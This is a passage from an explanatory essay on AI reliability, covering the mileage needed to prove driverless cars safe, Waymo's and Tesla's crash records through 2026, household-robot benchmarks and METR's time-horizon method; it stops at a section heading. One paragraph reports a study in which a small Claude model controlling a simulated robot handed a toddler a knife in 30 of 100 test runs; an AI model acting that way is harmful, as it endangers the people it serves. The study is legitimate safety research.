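The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is very small. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing 2.996 by p gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

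This best case assumes no deaths. One death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years with the same fleet. The required distance grows as cars get safer. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers takes 2.75 billion miles without a death.

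Mileage estimates vary with the method and the standard of proof. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites figures of 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye for different degrees of improvement. It criticises the underlying models, including RAND's, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The basic argument predates driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) names two aerospace papers that came almost 25 years before RAND's.

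Koopman called the RAND paper "dated" in the same discussion, because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the formula assumes an unchanging car. If engineers replace the software after 200 million miles, those miles count towards the total only if the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is part of what the test was supposed to show.

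But a car can be safe even if its safety is hard to prove. Proof also takes far fewer miles for less severe harm. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Google's fleet drove only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before selling rides to the public. A company that starts with weaker evidence, as Waymo did, can collect the remaining miles in service, though its passengers and other road users bear the risk while it does.

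### Simulators that oversample danger

Testers can shorten safety testing by making dangerous events more frequent than they are on the road. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create such events around the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, the researchers removed the long stretches when other road users behave as expected and kept moments such as a driver running a red light. They also tried the method with a physical car driving on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

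The raw crash count from such a simulator would greatly exaggerate the danger, so testers have to correct for the extra events. Suppose that on real roads another driver runs a red light in front of the car once every million miles, and the car fails to avoid a crash in one case out of 100. The true rate is then one crash per 100 million miles. A simulator that makes red-light runners 1,000 times more frequent produces 10,000 of them in 10 million miles, and about 100 crashes. Testers count each crash as one thousandth of a crash, which gives 0.1 crashes in 10 million miles and so matches the true rate. Observing 100 such crashes on real roads would take 10 billion miles.

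Feng and colleagues report that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient without biasing the result. If the same gain applied to Kalra and Paddock's problem, it would cut the 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

This depends on the simulator's accuracy. If red-light runners are twice as common in reality as the testers believe, the corrected rate for that kind of crash is half what it should be. The US National Science Foundation's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* says the researchers concentrated on moving objects and road geometry, and could add weather and other conditions later. Koopman had objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Oversampling therefore works well for the first of his two cars, whose 100 kinds of surprise engineers can list, but for the second car it cannot make an event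 more frequent if nobody has put it into the simulator.

Testers who use simulation must also decide what counts as a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct driving depends on whom it endangers. The paper measures how many seconds the car was from a collision at the closest moment, and estimates how often this falls below a safe limit, rather than using a simple pass or fail.

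### The march of nines

Karpathy told Patel that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and a product needs several more. He recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, after which he thought the technology was very close. In about five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

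That is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Karpathy did not say whether he was counting trips, miles or decisions, so any forecast from these figures is rough. Patel said human drivers make a mistake about every 400,000 miles. A car that fails once every 10 miles would need about 4.6 more nines to match that, which would take roughly 8 to 12 years at Tesla's pace.

Each added nine of reliability can take the same amount of work but ten times as much data, if the work is what engineers do with each failure and the data is the driving needed to find it. Suppose engineers have to study 100 failures each time they cut the failure rate by nine-tenths. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles produces 100 failures in 100,000 miles. After the repairs it fails once every 10,000 miles, so the next 100 failures take a million miles. After another round of repairs, 100 failures take ten million miles.

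With a fixed fleet, each nine would take ten times as long as the last. If the company also increases its driving tenfold for each nine, with more cars or more simulation, the nines arrive at a steady pace, like the runner on Novella's field whose speed grows as fast as the segments do. But at a dollar a mile, the driving for those three batches of failures would cost $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. In 2025, Karpathy thought Waymo still had few cars because they were not economical.

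This example also assumes that 100 failures are always enough, which isn't true for Koopman's second car. If each repair covers only one kind of surprise, the first tenfold improvement takes about 90,000 repairs and 230 billion miles. The work per nine therefore stays constant only if repairs keep covering large families of cases as the cases get rarer. Koopman (2026) thinks that catching enough of these cases to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

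## Driverless cars: the record from 2004 to 2026

In March 2004, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best of the 15 entrants got about seven miles, or 5% of the way. Nineteen months later, with the goal nearly unchanged, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six of eleven finalists completed a 60-mile course in a mock city, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles. But DARPA had closed all three courses to the public, and none had pedestrians.

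### Forecasts for 2020, and the withdrawals

Three carmakers' forecasts for driverless cars were wrong. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In 2017 General Motors said that it would launch robotaxis in large cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year.

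Many companies then gave up. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, Apple closed its car project, and several start-ups quit or ran out of money, according to strangecosmos in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, abandoned its driverless lorries in 2023.

The most prominent failure was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors once valued at $30 billion. In 2023 it had 400 vehicles in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a collision, but here it caused further injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and state officials accused the company of withholding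 footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

These withdrawals show that the remaining work cost more than the owners were willing to pay. They are weaker evidence that the work was getting harder, since an owner may also quit because a competitor is ahead.

### Miles per takeover

California requires companies that test cars with a safety driver to report each year how often the driver took over or the software gave up control. Waymo's average distance between takeovers rose from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to almost 30,000 in 2020, then fell to about 8,000 in 2021. The drop came as Waymo was expanding its tests in San Francisco, where the streets are busier than in the suburbs it had used before.

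A company can raise its miles per takeover by testing on easy roads, and it has some freedom to decide which takeovers count. The figure also leaves out trips with no one at the wheel, which matter most for autonomy. In 2022 Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per takeover and Waymo about 17,000. Within a year Cruise had lost its permits, while Waymo was still expanding.

### Waymo's driverless service

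Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023. Its total through December 2025 was 170 million miles, and by then the fleet was covering over 4 million miles a week, or a million in less than two days. Waymo reports that the total reached 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026.

Waymo's paid rides also grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and calculated that a million a week was likely by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives about 50,000 a week for May 2024 and more than 500,000, as reported by Waymo, for 2026. Growth slowed, since rides had increased about fivefold in each of the first two years but only roughly doubled after that. State data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California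 Rides Hit A Record* show about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026, but nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger.

In November 2026 Waymo had 13 US markets according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, or 15 according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars used freeways in five of these markets until that month, when Waymo stopped all driverless freeway trips. Public driverless service remains largely untested in snow. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars without a driver in Denver, at first only for employees.

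### Crashes compared with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers that Waymo lists is a 2025 article by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo. According to eWeek's report on the article, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. No journal has reviewed the newer totals, but Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

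The method compares crashes per mile. Waymo must report even minor collisions to the federal government, but the comparison uses only those with an injury or an inflated airbag. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties and cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a county. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

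The table gives the results for crashes with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 |

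The overall reduction is 82%. It would be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, so the correction does not account for most of the difference. The percentages also depend on how well local people drive. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers in San Francisco have more than twice as many injury crashes per mile. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles.

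*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues' earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far and the reduction has barely changed, although Waymo also entered new cities in that time, which broadened the task. The lack of change may partly be because almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. In some of these, another driver may have hit a Waymo from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

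Waymo's cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected from human drivers after 170 million miles, 94% fewer after 220 million and 95% fewer after 271 million. Each percentage implies a cumulative total of about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers by June 2026. That would mean no new ones in the last 100 million miles. But Waymo classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the total may rise.

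Deaths are still too rare to compare separately. At the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would occur in 271 million miles. A few people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo's comparison counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, whoever caused them.

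The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Insurance data partly address the effect of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Neither figure compares Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, which would be a harder test.

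Good results at one company do not mean that driverless software in general is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without supervision inside a defined area. The software had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

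### More crashes at a lower rate

A growing fleet can have more crashes every year even as its crash rate per mile falls. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US driverless cars of all brands had 9.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Total incidents still almost doubled because the cars drove about 3.3 times as far. The mileage is a rough extrapolation from Waymo's announcements.

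*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a downward trend in an older series, incidents per mile in California between December 2020 and November 2024, but a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if there were no real trend (p = 0.274).

### School buses, floods and roadworks

Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has said that every week or month the company's fleet meets a situation that a person might meet once in a lifetime. Waymo equates 270 million miles with more than 300 lifetimes of driving, so at 4 million miles a week the fleet drives more than four lifetimes a week.

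Several faults became visible at this scale. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after cars passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May 2026 the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets, a fault that also led to a recall. These recalls were mostly software changes, and both a single fault and a single successful repair can reach every car in the fleet.

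Freeway roadworks have been a harder problem to fix. Waymo opened freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

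California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. The company replied that nobody was hurt and there was no collision on Route 101. Many dangerous mistakes cause no injury or collision, so crash statistics miss them. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, so its 82% reduction is not evidence that the ban was unnecessary.

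Human drivers already had to deal with stopped buses, floods and roadworks. The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 combined another old problem, dark traffic lights, with a new one, reliance on a shared group of remote workers. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that answers came late, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

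### What remote staff do

Waymo calls its remote help "fleet response". Staff may choose a lane for a stopped car, and strangecosmos writes that they sometimes draw a path for it to follow. The car still steers and brakes itself, so staff are not driving it by remote control.

The most important number missing from this record is how often Waymo's cars need help from staff. Cruise said in November 2023 that its own cars received help every four to five miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need help 800,000 to a million times a week. Waymo's rate may be far lower, but nobody can tell from its crash figures, which measure the combined performance of the cars and the staff who help them.

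### The sceptics' case

The small size of Waymo's fleet suggests to strangecosmos that the company itself doesn't consider driving solved. Waymo had about 600 vehicles in 2020 and 2,000 in August 2025, although in 2018 it had signed agreements to buy up to 82,000. It also decides street by street where its cars may go, and relies on detailed maps that it updates with information such as the location of roadworks. The essay suggests that engineers may adjust the software to each neighbourhood by hand, which would be impractical for the whole world, but acknowledges that this isn't definitely confirmed.

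The June 2026 recall suggests that the fleet had nearly doubled in ten months, though it remained tiny compared with the numbers in the 2018 agreements. Waymo also opened cities faster. It began carrying members of the public in Dallas and Houston in February 2026, was preparing four more cities at once in July, and opened the Dallas and Houston services to everyone in August. If every new city needed as much work as the first, this pace would be hard to sustain without many more engineers. Even strangecosmos thinks each new area probably needs less special work than the last, but doubts the amount will ever become negligible.

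Both sides could be right, because they are discussing different goals. Waymo's results are strong evidence that its cars, with remote help, have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas. The sceptics are talking about cars that can drive anywhere a person could, without help. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, declined in June 2025 to predict when that would happen. Waymo can even move further from that goal while its safety figures improve, as it did in November 2026 when it stopped driving on freeways.

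### Tesla's narrower service

Tesla has pursued the open goal more directly. It used data from its customers' cars to try to build software that could drive on any road, and expected to turn ordinary Teslas into robotaxis. In 2025 strangecosmos, who had once believed in this approach, concluded that it had not worked.

By November 2026, Tesla was running robotaxis without supervisors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis registered in Texas, including 573 Cybercabs, a two-seat model with no steering wheel or pedals that began carrying passengers in Austin in September. Tesla still used safety supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Cybercabs did not operate late at night, and federal regulators were examining whether their design met safety standards.

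There is too little evidence to compare Tesla's safety with Waymo's. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays a report by the electric-car site Electrek, counts four minor crashes in driverless service and four more with a test driver on board. Calculating a crash rate would also require the miles driven. The driverless cars also stay mainly on slower roads and avoid highways. Across 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, the median speed before impact was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29.

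In November Tesla began taking orders for Cybercabs from invited private buyers, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software. These cars will work only inside Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida.

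## Robots that handle objects

Unlike a driverless car, which avoids touching things, a robot that loads a dishwasher has to pick up dozens of objects without dropping or breaking them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

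The usual explanation is that evolution had millions of years to refine sight, balance and grasping, so people use these skills without effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, so they underestimate how difficult it is. If this is right, machines should master board games and exams before everyday physical skills.

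The order has roughly held, though some physical skills are well ahead of others. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models got full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But a separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the models did not have to solve walking themselves. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

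The paradox may also partly reflect which tasks people compare. Chess is hard for people and easy for machines, while clearing a table is the reverse. Few writers mention tasks that are easy for both, such as noticing that a light is on, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. In a random sample of tasks, difficulty for people might be only weakly related to difficulty for machines. Moravec's comparison is also uneven, since checkers is one game with fixed rules, while a one-year-old's perception and mobility cover thousands of situations. Factory robots have for decades done physical tasks that are similarly narrow, such as moving identical parts between fixed positions.

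### From camera images to movements

A robot policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which engineers make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the robot's joint positions, and a code for the task, where other policies take a written instruction. A smaller network then produces the next 30 steps, about one second of movement. Each step is a list of numbers that control the base, torso, arms and grippers.

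The network learns to produce movements by removing noise from them. During training, the software takes a recorded movement a and some random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

tε + (1 − t)a

The network takes this mixture and the camera images as input and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches a movement that suits the scene. This works better than predicting an average. If half the recordings go left around a vase and half go right, the average path goes through the vase, but different starting noise can lead the network to either of the two good paths. The robot performs some or all of the movement, takes new camera images and repeats the process.

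There is no store of recorded robot movements comparable to the text that language models learn from, so people usually have to steer robots by remote control and record the movements. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a contest in simulated housework, gave entrants 20,000 such recordings totaling 1,950 hours, or about 81 days. In the title of a paper cited in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026), the roboticist Ken Goldberg puts the "data gap" in robotics at 100,000 years and claims that "good old-fashioned engineering" can close it.

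Some companies collect videos of people instead. *Introducing Index*, from the humanoid-robot maker Figure, describes a phone app that people use to send the company recordings of everyday tasks. Figure says the app processes 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it would take 65 minutes to match the length of the BEHAVIOR recordings. But a video of a person doesn't show what motor commands a robot would need or how much force would act on its fingers.

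Remote control makes robot videos hard to interpret. If a person steers a robot while it folds a shirt, the video shows that the motors and grippers are good enough, but it is not evidence that the software could do the job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore counts only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots in use today, which follow fixed scripts or a remote operator's commands.

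### Simulated housework, 2025 and 2026

In the BEHAVIOR contest, first held as part of the NeurIPS 2025 conference, people supply the training recordings, but software controls the robot during the test. The robot, which has a wheeled base, two arms and two-fingered grippers, attempts tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The Q-score is the average share of each task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. A robot that puts away three of four cups scores 0.75 for that task, but the task doesn't count as a full success.

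The table's provisional results for 2025 come from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. Those for 2026 come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by the runners-up, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), and from a Chinese news article about the winners, 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026). All the scores are from test scenes that the organisers kept private.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
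| Simulated homes and other scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, relative to the average human recording | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.26 | about 0.68 |
| Winner's full successes | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Runner-up's full successes | 11.4% | 41.2% |

The winning team in 2026, from Huawei, had come fourth in 2025 with 7.6% full successes. Half of the 2026 tasks were new, so the two years' results are not fully comparable. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, give a closer comparison. On the 50 tasks common to both years, their policy's Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite a shorter time limit. They ran the 2026 test themselves, and they attribute the gain mainly to longer training, more recordings, model improvements and bug fixes.

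Small failure rates per step add up over a long task. Suppose each task has 20 steps and one failed step ruins the whole task. The winners' results then imply that the failure rate per step fell from about 10% to 3.6% in one year, a little under half a nine. That is close to the pace Karpathy recalled from Tesla. Completing 99% of tasks would require a failure rate per step of 0.05%, another 1.9 nines. At the same pace, that would take about four years, but two contests are too few to establish a pace.

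The 2026 policy of Larchenko and colleagues scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks but zero on eight. For 14 difficult tasks they replaced it with GPT-6 Astra, which practised on training scenes, wrote itself instructions and then controlled the robot by writing short programs. Astra averaged 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the policy. This gap overstates Astra's general advantage, because they picked some of the tasks after Astra had done better on them in trials. A typical attempt with Astra took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was processing, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue.

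The Huawei team's approach resembled the engineering that Goldberg recommends. According to 网易, a coding agent built programs from established tools for mapping, planning and control, then used videos of failed attempts to revise them. People could correct the agent during this stage. For each task, the finished system chose between these programs and a learned policy. Hand-built robot software normally needs more human work for every added task, and the team is betting that an agent can take over a growing part of that work.

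Simulated robots have already passed 99% success on a narrower goal. Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, reports winning another simulated contest with 99.3% success over 1,000 unpublished starting positions per task. The next two teams got 99.1% and 98.9%.

### Unfamiliar homes and adapted warehouses

In September 2026 Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 software in 30 homes around San Francisco that were new to the system. The robot had to collect toys, fold towels and make beds, and only completed tasks counted as successes. It succeeded in 56% of attempts after training on Figure's recordings of people, and in 9% when engineers trained the software from scratch, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. These are the company's own figures, and the three chores are a small part of housework.

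*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, compared two policies on a real robot across 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts per task. The group's policy succeeded in 58% of attempts, and π0.5, a widely used model from 2025, succeeded in 27%. Both the home and tabletop results are far below what an owner would need to let a robot do the dishes unsupervised.

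Warehouse robots do much better, partly because companies can design the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable, and perhaps 99.9%. At 500 items an hour, a robot that called a person after every failure would need help five times an hour at 99% reliability and once every two hours at 99.9%. The site would therefore still need a person, though one person could look after many robots.

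Factories are also giving humanoid robots less orderly work. Genbeta reports that BMW has confirmed an earlier Figure robot helped build more than 30,000 cars in ten months by positioning sheet metal for welding. In June 2026, BMW announced a project in which Figure's newer robot picks up jumbled components and arranges them for assembly. Output figures like BMW's don't measure how often workers had to step in.

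### Touch, and one failure in 100 million hours

Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst expected a real market for personal robots in ten years, and in 2005, a South Korean minister promised one in every household by 2020 (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, 2026).

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is among the best-known sceptics. He argued in September 2025 that humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos of people, because videos don't capture the sense of touch that human hands depend on. He later forecast that robots in actual use will still be much less dexterous than people after 2036, which leaves open the possibility that the gap will eventually close.

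Several results support his view of touch. When Artificial Analysis told the nine language models that a dish was fragile, seven still broke it at least once. A robot from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, can turn a key without force sensing, but takes about five times as long as a person. But engineers can add touch sensing, and Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its fingers. Many chores may also need less dexterity than a human hand provides. People completed the recorded BEHAVIOR tasks by controlling a robot with two-fingered grippers, though only in a simulator.

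In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis bases his case on safety. He wants machines that reason as well as learn and that fail at safety-critical tasks only about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, a level he calls "currently impossible to achieve with AI components". He argues that engineers trust conventional systems because they can prove how those systems will behave, whereas an AI system's behaviour emerges from millions of learned parameters. He had already written in *Autonomous Systems* (2018) that machine learning could meet only a small portion of what autonomous systems need.

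A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous work. A fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night would have one failure about every 14 months. Showing such a rate by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Human driving causes about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 27 times Sifakis's limit, assuming the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used and an average speed of 25 miles per hour. A home robot could therefore exceed his limit and still be as safe as activities that society accepts.

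His limit also applies only to dangerous failures, not to ones like a dropped towel. Engineers can make other failures less dangerous without improving the AI. For example, Vulcan works in an area that people do not enter. In a home, designers could limit a robot's speed and force, but they cannot keep the family out, so making failures less dangerous is much harder there than in a warehouse.

### Transfer between robots, homes and tasks

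The data shortage may not be a lasting obstacle, because there is good evidence that robots don't need separate recordings for every new task and building. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model could make beds and hang up towels in entirely new homes. The company reports that 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of the model's training came from other robots, the web and similar sources, rather than from mobile robots doing housework.

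The company also retrained the model without parts of this mixture. Web data helped mainly in unfamiliar cases, while recordings from stationary robots in many other homes helped in both familiar and unfamiliar ones. According to Physical Intelligence, the full model followed 94% of instructions in unfamiliar cases, compared with 80% without the web data and 33% without the recordings from other homes. In familiar cases, success fell from 83% to 82% without the web data and to 57% without the recordings.

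Other groups have found similar effects. *OmniAct* (2026) reports that training a policy on more kinds of robot body improved its control of simulated bodies it had never encountered. *Openpi Comet* (2025), that year's BEHAVIOR runner-up, reports gains from scaling up both the general and the task-specific stages of training. Rivière and Denain also describe a Toyota comparison, covering 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. But they consider transfer the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations still show a robot that engineers have tuned for one task in one setting.

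Policies can also learn to recover from mistakes, something the BEHAVIOR recordings rarely show. In a coffee-making test with a real robot, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* added a small network that used the record of a failed attempt to change the next one. After failing at one step with the paper filter, the robot completed it in 94 of 100 trials, compared with 14 when the original policy tried again. At another filter step, the number rose from 8 to 82. Both kinds of failure were already known, so these results don't show that the robot could recover from a new kind.

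It is less clear whether each improvement costs more than the last. Larchenko and colleagues got higher scores on hard tasks by using slow, expensive runs, but better tools can quickly reduce such costs. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With improved control software and the same model, successes rose from five to ten out of ten attempts, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

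More capable robots also expose problems that clumsier ones never reached. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave Claude models everyday situations in which a helper could do harm. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to answer in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. Parents already have to keep knives away from toddlers, but nobody could discover that a robot might hand one to a child until robots were able to fetch knives.

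## Software agents: tasks of growing length

Like household robots, AI agents that write software can spoil a long task with one mistake. Researchers have measured this problem more closely in software, because programs can check an agent's work and the agent can attempt the same task many times. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

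### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR combines their successful times using the geometric mean, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate.

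An agent then makes about six attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t minutes, the agent's probability of success p follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If β is 0.7, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour then has odds of 1 to 1 on one-hour tasks, 1 to 2 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on 15-minute tasks. METR's results for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched this example almost exactly, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

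A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and a model can succeed consistently on some of those tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

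### From four minutes to a working week

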